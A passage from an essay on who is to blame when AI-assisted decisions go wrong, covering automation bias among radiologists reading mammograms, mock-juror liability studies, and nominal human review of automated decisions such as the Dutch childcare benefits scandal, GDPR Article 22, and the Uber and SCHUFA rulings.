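| Supplier of the cleaning software | Processing removes it from the image |
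| Managers of the brain atlas, and the hospitals that supplied its scans | Matching the image to the average brain makes it invisible |
| Researchers who chose the measurements | The disease alters a feature they did not measure |
| Programmers of the classifier | A software fault labels the scan healthy |
| Doctor | She rejects a correct warning |
| Engineers who set up the neural network | Their settings lead it to label the scan healthy |
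| Suppliers of the training images | None of their images shows this form of the disease |

The doctor in this list makes the opposite error to Nora's. Nora accepted a false result, so someone else must have made a mistake first, and her own mistake, if she made one, was failing to catch it. The list also leaves out the hospital that bought the software and decided how many scans she would read in a day.

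Verdicchio and Perin use the example against a 2020 proposal by Bitterman and colleagues, who adapted the levels of automation for self-driving cars to medicine. The proposal's five levels run from software that presents data to software that works alone, and liability falls on either the clinician or the developer. Choosing between those two is too simple when so many others contributed. An investigator has to find out at what stage the tumour was missed. The image may not have captured it, or the network's training data may not have included one like it. Verdicchio and Perin concede that it would be very difficult to prove in court whose conduct caused the harm.

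### Noticing an error without looking for one

The main objection to the principle of confidence is that it excuses Nora from checking the system's conclusions, when she can only notice signs of an error by checking them. Verdicchio and Perin take this objection from the Spanish legal scholars Carlos Romeo Casabona and Guillermo Lazcoz Moratinos, and call it a serious concern.

It applies more to some signs than to others. Nora can learn that the software has stopped flagging anyone, or that its maker has issued a warning, without rereading a single mammogram. She may also have information about the patient that the software lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) gives such contextual information as a reason why handing radiology over entirely to AI may not be best. If the patient's notes mention a lump, Nora has reason to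 doubt a clear result. She is then like Rosen's walker in the woods, who had to watch for boundary signs but did not have to search the land records.

The objection is much stronger when the only sign of the tumour is in the image. Whether Nora should have seen it depends on whether her job was to read that image herself, and we can't determine that from the principle of confidence. If the hospital's procedure requires her to read every mammogram, trusting the software doesn't excuse her for not looking. If the procedure lets the software clear some mammograms on its own, she did nothing wrong by leaving those unread, and any fault lies with whoever adopted the procedure.

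Verdicchio and Perin hope that explainable AI will make signs of error easier to spot. Such a system might highlight the areas of an image that contributed most to its result, allowing the doctor "alert confidence". They admit that a highlight can also mislead her by drawing her attention away from the tumour to another area. A finding of no tumour is harder still to explain with highlights, because the software has found nothing suspicious to mark.

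The available evidence gives limited support to this hope. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points. When explanations accompanied the biased predictions, accuracy still fell by about nine points.

### Withdrawing the principle for opaque systems

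In their conclusion, Verdicchio and Perin severely limit the principle. When a machine-learning system is opaque, they consider it imprudent to rely on it and suggest that the doctor should make her own diagnosis, even if there is no visible sign of a malfunction. Recent image classifiers tend to use deep learning, so this exception covers much of the software that the principle was meant to apply to. If Nora's system is opaque, she was at fault for accepting its result without making her own diagnosis.

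One of their reasons is that patients have a right to an explanation before they consent to treatment, and doctors cannot explain results they do not understand. Another is that opacity makes it hard to assess risks in advance or find out afterwards what went wrong.

One could object that doctors often prescribe treatments without knowing why they work. Verdicchio and Perin answer that a doctor can usually find evidence about a treatment and guide the patient through it, whereas an opaque system replaces the doctor's reasoning altogether.

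That difference matters for consent, but less for blame. A doctor who has no idea how a network recognises tumours may still know that it misses one cancer in ten among patients like hers. She can then decide sensibly how far to rely on it, and would decide less well if she understood its workings but not its error rate. So a ban on relying on opaque systems seems too strict as a standard of care. A better rule would let her rely on an opaque system for tasks on which someone has properly tested it, and require an independent diagnosis for other tasks.

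### How doctors respond to wrong advice

Doctors find it harder to make an independent diagnosis once the software has given its answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious the findings look. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

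| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from bad advice, because radiologists without any advice would presumably have scored in between. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, also notes that the system was simulated, so the figures do not carry over directly to practice.

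AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a small study published in July 2026 by a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers assessed mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

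The tool's false alarms did less damage. In the 14 cases where it marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared the patient 39% of the time, compared with 21% without AI. Chen's team suggested that readers may dismiss false alarms, and advised vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers.

Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers scrutinised the missed cancers slightly less. They fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second, down from 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time, down from 0.56. These changes are much smaller than the fall in sensitivity. Perhaps some readers looked at the tumour and then trusted the software over their own judgement, though these averages can't show that. Every reader also did the unaided round first, so the order of the rounds may have affected the results.

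Automation bias also occurs when clinicians read MRI scans. In a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues, 40 clinicians looked for ruptured knee ligaments on MRI scans of 200 ligaments, with and without AI. Bauer reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. They could still have made fewer errors with AI than without it. For example, if a clinician made 40 errors alone and 22 with AI, and 10 of the 22 came from following bad advice, automation bias would account for 45.5% of the errors made with AI, even though the clinician made 18 fewer errors in total.

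Experience offered more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of nine radiologists looking for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's blood vessels). When the AI marked harmless features as aneurysms, inexperienced readers rated 7 in 30 scans as unremarkable, down from 19 in 30. Very experienced readers still rated 19 in 30 as unremarkable. The groups were very small, and the result may not apply to missed tumours, because a false alarm, unlike a missed tumour, gives an expert something specific to examine and reject.

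AI can also affect a doctor's confidence when she does not change her answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (June 2026) examined why trainee radiologists revised their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

Automation bias is a problem for the principle of confidence, under which serious doubts trigger the duty to contradict. If Nora is slightly suspicious of a shadow and the software's clear result reassures her, the bias has removed the doubt that should have made her look again. She can protect herself by recording her own reading before she opens the software's.

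### The cost of rechecking every negative

If Nora had to make her own diagnosis in every case, she would need a great deal of time. Suppose 10,000 women have a screening mammogram and 60 of them have cancer. The software flags 500 mammograms, including those of 54 women with cancer. It clears the other 9,500, including those of the remaining six. Only about one in 1,600 of the cleared mammograms belongs to a woman with cancer, and a radiologist who rechecks them all will not find all six.

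Readers in Chen's study took a median of 25 seconds over a mammogram on which the software had marked nothing. At that speed, the doctor would take 66 hours to recheck 9,500 mammograms. The number of cancers she finds depends on whether she already knows the software's answer, so the table uses both of the study's sensitivity figures, 39% and 71%. The last row assumes that the software also gives each mammogram a risk score and that four of the six missed cancers are in the highest-scoring tenth of the mammograms it cleared.

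| What the radiologist rechecks | Hours | Missed cancers found | Hours per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,500, knowing the software cleared them | 66 | 2.3 | 28 |
| All 9,500, without knowing the software's result | 66 | 4.3 | 15 |
| The 950 with the highest scores, without knowing the result | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Rechecking also produces false alarms. If she recalls 2% of the healthy women in the first two rows, about 190 will have unnecessary further tests. If her time costs €150 an hour and each recall costs €200, rechecking costs about €48,000 in total. That is roughly €11,000 for each cancer found if she reads without knowing the result, and €20,000 if she knows it. By the Hand formula that is probably worth paying, since a woman can die from a delayed diagnosis. The radiologist's time is the harder constraint, because patients with symptoms may need the same 66 hours.

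These numbers are only illustrative, because Chen's test set contained far more cancers than a screening programme does, and someone who expects one tumour in 1,600 images may well be less alert. Still, it seems that a duty to recheck everything would not take an unreasonable amount of time, and that a rushed second look by someone who already knows the answer finds too few cancers for the time it takes. Rechecking the riskiest tenth finds more cancers than the first arrangement in a tenth of the time.

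They also show why a missed tumour is weak evidence of carelessness. Even without AI, the readers in the study missed 29% of these cancers. If Nora studies the image properly and still sees nothing, she has met her duty of conduct even if there was a tumour. She also cannot adopt the cheapest arrangement on her own, because the hospital must sort the mammograms by risk and hide the software's answers.

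### When refusing to use AI is careless

Refusing to use AI can be careless, just as relying on it can. The best-known evidence in screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and usually two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest. Screening with AI found more cancers and required far fewer readings.

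*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) defends the primacy of clinical judgement and opposes forcing doctors to automate. But it accepts that it is a failure of professional responsibility to decline, without justification, to use a tool that evidence shows reduces error in a particular clinical task. By that standard, a screening programme that could adopt the Swedish arrangement needs a reason not to.

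The programme might have a good reason for not using the software. Its scanners or patients may differ from those in the trial, or it may lack the staff to monitor the software. Some of the extra cancers the software finds may be slow-growing ones that would never have harmed the patient. A programme in which only one radiologist reads each mammogram cannot assume that it would see the same change as one that used two. These reasons justify a local test, but they become less convincing if the programme keeps repeating them without running one.

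In the MASAI trial, a radiologist looked at every mammogram in both groups, so the trial is evidence for using software and people together. It would be a mistake to cite it in defence of a hospital that let software clear low-risk cases without a human reader.

The duty also falls mainly on the institution. Nora cannot buy a screening system, and she would not be careless for working without one. If her hospital has a proven tool, ignoring it out of habit is harder to defend. Consulting the tool and then disagreeing with it is different from ignoring it. Verdicchio and Perin deny that doctors are obliged to align their verdicts with an AI system's, and a tool that is more accurate on average can still be wrong about Nora's patient.

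### How mock jurors judge radiologists

The public may be less tolerant of doctors who disagree with software. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues presented more than 1,300 people with a hypothetical malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants saw the radiologist as more culpable if AI had detected the abnormality. Bernstein said missing something that AI had detected could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI involved.

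Participants were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had also missed the abnormality, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In an earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), accepting AI advice also reduced a doctor's perceived liability. People would probably be less likely to hold Nora liable too, because she agreed with the AI that missed her patient's tumour.

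AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants who were told the AI's error rates judged radiologists who disagreed with it less severely. They were right to take the error rates into account. In the screening example, 446 of the 500 flagged women are healthy, so a radiologist who dismisses a flag will be right about nine times in ten. Someone who hears only that "the AI found it" may assume that no sensible doctor would have dismissed the flag.

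In a 2026 follow-up, mock jurors judged a radiologist who wrongly concluded that a CT scan showed no bleeding in the brain, although AI had flagged it as abnormal. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist reviewed the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist reviewed it twice. The harm was the same in both versions, so the jurors were responding to the radiologist's conduct, as a standard of due diligence would require. Still, more than half blamed a doctor who had looked twice and reached an honest but wrong conclusion, and some of them may have been judging the result.

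These studies tested Americans' reactions to written cases, whereas a real jury hears experts and deliberates. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that in some legal systems court-appointed experts determine liability instead of lay jurors. Still, a radiologist who fears an American jury has a reason to go along with AI whenever she is in doubt, which is the wrong incentive if she is supposed to have a duty to contradict it.

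### How the public divides blame within a hospital

The mock jurors judged only the radiologist. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, describes two online experiments in which people could also blame others. In the case they judged, an AI triage system, which decides how urgently patients need treatment, wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient died. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the hospital IT staff who had designed it, and the board that had commissioned it.

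The first experiment, with 260 participants, compared three arrangements. The nurse had to authorise each decision ("in the loop"), could intervene when necessary ("on the loop"), or had no role once the system was running ("out of the loop"). Participants rated the nurse's responsibility about the same in the first two arrangements, but very differently when she was out of the loop. Their ratings of the AI system's responsibility hardly changed.

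A second experiment, with 520 participants, compared hospitals that met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions with hospitals that did not. Participants blamed the IT staff and the board more when the hospital's design failed to meet the conditions. The effect was statistically significant but modest, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board, once the other factors are set aside. Ratings of the nurse did not differ significantly.

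People therefore seem to blame the board as well, without blaming the nurse any less. This can be correct, because blame is not a fixed quantity, and a careless nurse is still careless even if the board was too. But if a badly designed system left her no way to recognise the error, she deserves less blame than a nurse with a working system and a clear warning, and the ratings did not reflect that difference.

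A nurse on the loop does not necessarily deserve as much blame as one in it. A nurse in the loop must authorise every decision, so she has an occasion to look at each one. A nurse on the loop who supervises fifty decisions at once may have had no reason to look at the one that killed the patient. Participants in the drone experiment felt responsible for a crash they could not have prevented, and observers may make the same mistake about a nurse who merely had the power to step in.

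Such findings matter to a hospital that wants its rules to seem fair, or that expects to be sued. But they cannot show who was at fault, because fault depends on what each person could have known and done before the patient died. That is often harder to judge once everyone knows the AI was wrong.

### Validation, training and time

*Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) reviewed 42 publications on human control of medical AI. When the publications named anyone who makes control possible, it was usually the designer (19 mentions), followed by legislators and researchers. When they named someone who exercises control, it was usually the clinician (25 mentions). They rarely named hospitals as making control possible, though hospitals choose the software and organise the work.

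Bleher and Braun (2022) explain in *Diffused responsibility* that in Germany the head physician is legally responsible for a department, while the hospital's management is responsible for its staff and equipment. The attending doctor may still be sued personally for malpractice. Several of them can be responsible for the same missed tumour, each for a different failing.

Management should first find out whether the system works on the hospital's own patients. A single accuracy figure is weak evidence of this. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, warns that a system can score well by getting the common cases right while failing on the rare ones that decide the diagnosis. In the screening example, software that cleared everybody would be 99.4% accurate and miss all 60 cancers. Average results can also hide failure on one form of a disease, so the hospital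 should ask for separate figures for each form.

A small local trial will not show how often the software misses cancers, because the hospital can expect only three cancers among 500 ordinary mammograms. The hospital would learn more by running the software on 200 old mammograms from women who turned out to have cancer. If the designer claims that the software misses one in ten, the hospital should see about 20 misses. If it sees 50, something is wrong, perhaps with the scanner or the training images. The hospital should repeat the test after any major change to either, because a result from the old equipment no longer justifies Nora's confidence.

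Nora's training has to cover what the system is authorised to do, how often it misses cancers and of what kind, and whom to tell when its results look odd. Without this information she cannot recognise when she has a duty to contradict the system, and her ignorance is then the hospital's fault. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, cites recent studies that question the assumption that people and AI will catch each other's errors. It also mentions the danger that doctors may reject good advice, which a course that only warns against trusting software could make worse. Practice cases with known answers, including some where the software is wrong, would let radiologists find out whether they tend to trust it too much or too little.

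Software can also weaken the skill a doctor needs to correct it. Gitau observes that hospitals adopt AI partly because experts are scarce, and that experts who hand routine work to it may gradually lose the ability to spot its errors. Regularly reading images without the software would help doctors keep that ability, though it would take up some of the time the software saves.

Hospitals often buy an AI system to save time, so time is the resource they are most tempted to cut. Suppose the managers give Nora ten seconds for each mammogram the system has cleared, and tell patients that a radiologist reads every image. She misses a tumour that she would probably have seen in thirty seconds. Most of the blame belongs to the managers, because they could have foreseen the result and they misled the patients. Nora deserves some blame if she signed hundreds of reports stating that she had examined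 the images properly, when she could have refused to sign or told the managers that ten seconds was too short.

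## The official who signs an automated decision

Nora could look at the mammogram, but an official who reviews a fraud score may see only that the score is high, with no way of knowing what produced it. She signs the decision anyway, so officially a person made it. This is nominal review, meaning human approval that the rules require but that has no realistic chance of changing the outcome. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a well-known case, although officials there also did harm that no software required.

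### How the risk model selected families

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. At the time of the scandal, it paid up to 96% for families on low incomes and 33.3% for those on high incomes. The tax authorities paid in advance and calculated the exact entitlement afterwards, so honest families sometimes had to return money.

In 2013 the tax authorities adopted a "risk classification model" to find applications likely to be wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model, drawing on 2020 reports by the Dutch data protection authority and a parliamentary committee. Developers built it by comparing correct and incorrect past applications. It gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors and added them up. It also included a self-learning algorithm, which could change how it worked without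 a programmer's instructions. The authorities automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to an official.

One risk factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Suppose two parents submit otherwise identical applications that each score 48 points on the other factors, and officials review everything above 50. If lacking Dutch citizenship adds 3 points, officials review only the foreign parent's application. The government denied that this made nationality a risk factor. Amnesty International seems clearly right in its reply that a model which separates Dutch citizens from everyone else distinguishes by nationality, even if it treats all other nationalities alike.

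### What the officials knew and what they could do

Officials had to look for an error without being told why an application had scored highly, so they could not tell whether citizenship had been the deciding factor. Selection by the model also suspended the family's payments immediately, so an official who found nothing wrong could not have prevented the suspension.

Officials then had the power to label a family as fraudsters, however small the error. If a signature was missing from the childcare contract, or the parents had paid their own share late, the authorities could reclaim everything they had paid and stop future benefits. They also had a reason to be harsh, because they had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for their new detection methods.

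Some of the discrimination did not involve the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the authorities investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

Families often had to repay tens of thousands of euros at once. Poorer families owed more because they had received more. If childcare cost €15,000 a year, a family whose benefit covered 96% of the cost would have to return €14,400, and one whose benefit covered 33.3% would have to return about €5,000. When a family labelled as fraudsters had received over €10,000 in a year or owed over €3,000 in total, the authorities added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking it. That finding meant the family could not repay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.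 Some lost their homes, and some marriages broke up under the strain.

### Who answered for the scandal

In 2016 and 2017, four government advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. The scandal became public in 2018, and in December 2020 the parliamentary committee published its findings in *Unprecedented Injustice*. The cabinet resigned the following month but stayed on as a caretaker government, and its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next cabinet.

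Prosecutors did not open a criminal investigation into the tax authorities, according to a newspaper headline that Amnesty International cites. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received the money.

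None of this shows who was to blame. A cabinet that resigns takes responsibility for what an agency did, whether or not any minister was at fault. The state can pay compensation without identifying a careless official, and the lack of a prosecution does not show that everyone took care.

### When the law counts a decision as human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining automated decision-making* that refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and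 contest the result.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a human signature. If any human approval took a decision outside Article 22, an agency could avoid the restriction by having someone click "confirm". In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities therefore wrote that human involvement must be meaningful rather than token.

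*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's local councils, describes two legal roles for human review. Review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and data protection law can also require it. A meaningful review before the decision takes effect makes it a human decision, while a review after a complaint is a safeguard for a decision that software has already made. A Dutch family whose payments stopped as soon as it was selected could get only a review after a complaint.

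### SCHUFA, Uber and Ola

An organisation that supplies a score can claim that someone else makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores to lenders, who then approve or refuse loans. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Chiodo and colleagues interpret the case as an endpoint action that reverted to trivial monitoring. The lender formally made the final decision, but in practice the score determined it.

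Suppose an outside agency had supplied Amir's credit score and Ruth almost always followed such scores. Under the ruling, the agency could not escape Article 22 by pointing out that Ruth had signed the refusal. This makes it harder for the agency and the bank to avoid responsibility by blaming each other. The ruling does not show which of them was careless, since Article 22 assigns legal duties and each could have performed its duties well or badly.

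In February 2025 the same court ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. If they claim that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, they must take that claim to a court or regulator rather than refuse to answer. Without such an explanation, neither a parent nor a reviewing official can identify the mistake in a score.

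The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already examined human review in April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed their cases. The court held that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic. It ordered Ola to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and fraud-probability scores in automated decisions. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the company, because a driver cannot see what its staff did.

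In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber had automatically suspended drivers who had low ratings or were suspected of fraud, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. It has appealed (Mills & Reeve, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, 2026). Uber called the fine disproportionate and said that people now take part in these decisions (Biçer, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*, 2026). After the Amsterdam ruling, it would also have to show what those people do.

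### The British test

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards, although stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the UK regulator's description of this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

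The new law counts a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The regulator, then called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained this test in draft guidance on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome;
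- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take the relevant data into account.

The reviewer has to check every decision, not just a sample, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the software or typing in the data does not count as involvement. A human resources manager is involved if he looks at an employee's clocking-in records before deciding to issue a warning for lateness. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the person was involved.

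The consultation on this draft closed in May 2026. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, will probably not take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

### Five requirements for a real review

The law sets general standards, but past failures show more precisely what a reviewer needs. Many of these failures appear in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions.

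| Requirement | What it means | A case that raises doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer can change the result without fear of punishment | Polish job-centre advisers could override software that sorted jobseekers, but some managers discouraged or forbade it |
| Information | She can see the evidence and the reasons for the output | Dutch officials did not know why a family had a high score |
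| Time | She can examine the case before the decision takes effect | Social media moderators have seconds to judge content that software has flagged |
| Competence | She understands the subject and the software's limits | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a score for the risk of domestic violence |
| Disagreement | She overturns the output when it is wrong | Spanish police followed another domestic-violence system in 95% of cases |

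A reviewer usually needs all of the first four. Polish advisers had excessive workloads and little training, so a firmer right to override would not have helped them much. A Dutch official with a whole afternoon for each file would still not have known which factors in the model counted against the family.

How often reviewers disagree with the software is evidence of whether the other requirements are in place. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains the UK regulator's view that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

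A high rate of agreement proves little by itself. If the Spanish system was right in 95% of cases, a perfect reviewer would have agreed with it 95% of the time. A reviewer's rate of disagreement, d, depends on the share of outputs that are wrong (e), the share of those errors she catches (c), and the share of correct outputs she overturns (f).

d = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Suppose benefits software makes 10,000 decisions and 500 are wrong. Els, a careful official, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions. Her colleague Bram doesn't read the files and overturns 4% of the decisions at random to look independent.

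| Official | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Total overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Els | 300 | 95 | 395 |
| Bram | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The two officials disagree with the system almost equally often, although Els catches fifteen times as many errors. Officials could therefore easily meet a minimum quota of overrides without improving anything. To tell the two apart, an agency has to re-examine a sample of their files or give them files for which it already knows the right answer.

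### Green's objection to human oversight

Some critics think that rules requiring human review do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. The policies then make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because everyone assumes that a person will catch the errors. They also let agencies and software vendors avoid accountability by blaming the person who made the final decision, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

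Part of Green's evidence comes from experiments with risk assessments for criminal defendants. In one he ran with Yiling Chen, people who saw the algorithm's predictions still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they could not reliably judge how accurate it was.

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover welfare overpayments that ran from 2016 to 2019. The software compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. If a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits, averaging would show her earning A$1,000 a fortnight all year. She would then appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. An official could have found the mistake by looking at her payslips. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing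 the debt notices, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that many processed them without proper review because managers set targets that put volume before accuracy.

From 2017, Durham police in England used software to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) treats this as automation bias. That is plausible, but officers would probably also follow the ratings frequently if the ratings were good.

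The Dutch scandal is stronger evidence for Green's claim that people cannot provide the expected oversight than for his claim about blame. The officials could not check the score, as he would predict. But the public blamed the government at least as much as the officials who handled the files, and the cabinet fell. Human review does not always protect the people in charge, though here it took years for anyone senior to answer for what happened.

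Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human review works. The public could then examine and approve the plan. This process would have put useful pressure on the Dutch tax authorities, who did not assess the human rights risks before they adopted their model. But an agency that passes it will still make mistakes in individual cases, and families will need someone who can correct them.

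### Experiments with Dutch civil servants

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested how people use algorithmic advice. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after receiving a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. Other information in the file contradicted the prediction. If participants had automation bias, they would follow the algorithm more often than the expert despite the contradiction.

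They did not do so in the first experiment, with 605 participants, or in the second, with 904. The second experiment also tested "selective adherence", the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher from an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

In the third experiment, run shortly after the benefits scandal, 1,345 civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more aware of discrimination. This is reasonable but untested, because nobody ran the experiment on civil servants before the scandal. Civil servants may differ from the general public for other reasons, or they may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

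These results give reason not to assume that officials always defer to software. They also show that an official's overall rate of disagreement with the software can be a poor measure of her review. Suppose she reviews equal numbers of files from Dutch and foreign applicants, with the same share of mistaken fraud warnings in each group. If she overturns 6% of the warnings about Dutch applicants and 2% of those about foreign applicants, her overall rate is 4%, which looks healthy. An agency would notice the problem only if it compared the two groups.

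### How a better review could work

The EDPS shares many of Green's doubts but thinks better design can make human review effective. Its proposals include more time, training that shows officials real examples of software failure, and regular outside audits. It also suggests that officials record their own judgement before they see the software's.

That last proposal would not have worked in the Dutch system without a further change. Officials received only files with high scores, so they could infer a file's high score from the fact that they had received it. The authorities could have mixed in unlabeled, randomly chosen files, which would also have tested the model. If officials had found errors in 12 of 100 high-scoring files and 10 of 100 random ones, the score would have been only slightly better than random selection at finding errors.

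To keep airport screeners alert, software occasionally inserts a fake weapon into an X-ray image of a bag and tells the screener afterwards whether she caught it. A benefits office could keep its reviewers alert by planting files with known errors, as long as no real family's payments depended on them. This is easier to do with weapons, since people may disagree about whether a family meets a complicated rule.

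A second reviewer can also help. If two officials each catch 60% of errors independently, together they miss 40% of 40%, or 16%. The EDPS notes that reviewers who assess a case in parallel, without knowing each other's decision, are less likely to influence each other. But the 16% figure assumes that their misses are unrelated. Two Dutch officials who both lacked the reasons for a score would probably have missed the same errors.

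There is still little evidence that such reviews work in practice. In a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS describes, 1,400 professionals took part in experiments on hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system not designed to do so, and some received none. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. So even a reviewer with time and authority may fail to protect applicants if she thinks her employer wants something else. The Dutch target for recovering money would have undermined even a much better review.

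The proposals are worth trying, but the burden of proof should be on the agency. Like Green, the EDPS itself says that the design of human oversight must be based on empirical evidence, and warns against using people as a safety net for defective software.

### More involvement, less clarity about responsibility

Chiodo and colleagues argue that different kinds of review tend to fail in different ways. A person who can only let software proceed or stop it is especially prone to fatigue, automation bias and lack of courage. If she gives a single answer at the end, an unclear screen or lack of time does more damage because there is no later chance to correct her. If she and the software pass the task back and forth, she has more chances to catch mistakes, but confused roles and accumulated biases become more likely.

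The Dutch official gave an answer at the end, since she decided whether to label the family as fraudsters. The failures came from all five sources that Chiodo and colleagues list:

- **Machine.** The model penalised people for not being Dutch.
- **Workflow.** Payments stopped before anyone reviewed the file.
- **Interface.** Officials saw no reasons for the score.
- **Person.** Some officials were prejudiced.
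- **Outside pressures.** The authorities had to recover enough money to pay for the new methods.

Better training for officials would have dealt with only a small part of this.

Chiodo and colleagues recommend closer human involvement where possible. For example, an official who answered several questions during the assessment could tell the software to ignore citizenship. They say the questions make the process easier to explain, but that after a long exchange it is unavoidably hard to tell whose contribution led to the wrong result. For compensation, they suggest courts could borrow from British asbestos cases, in which an employer paid in proportion to a worker's exposure even though nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease.

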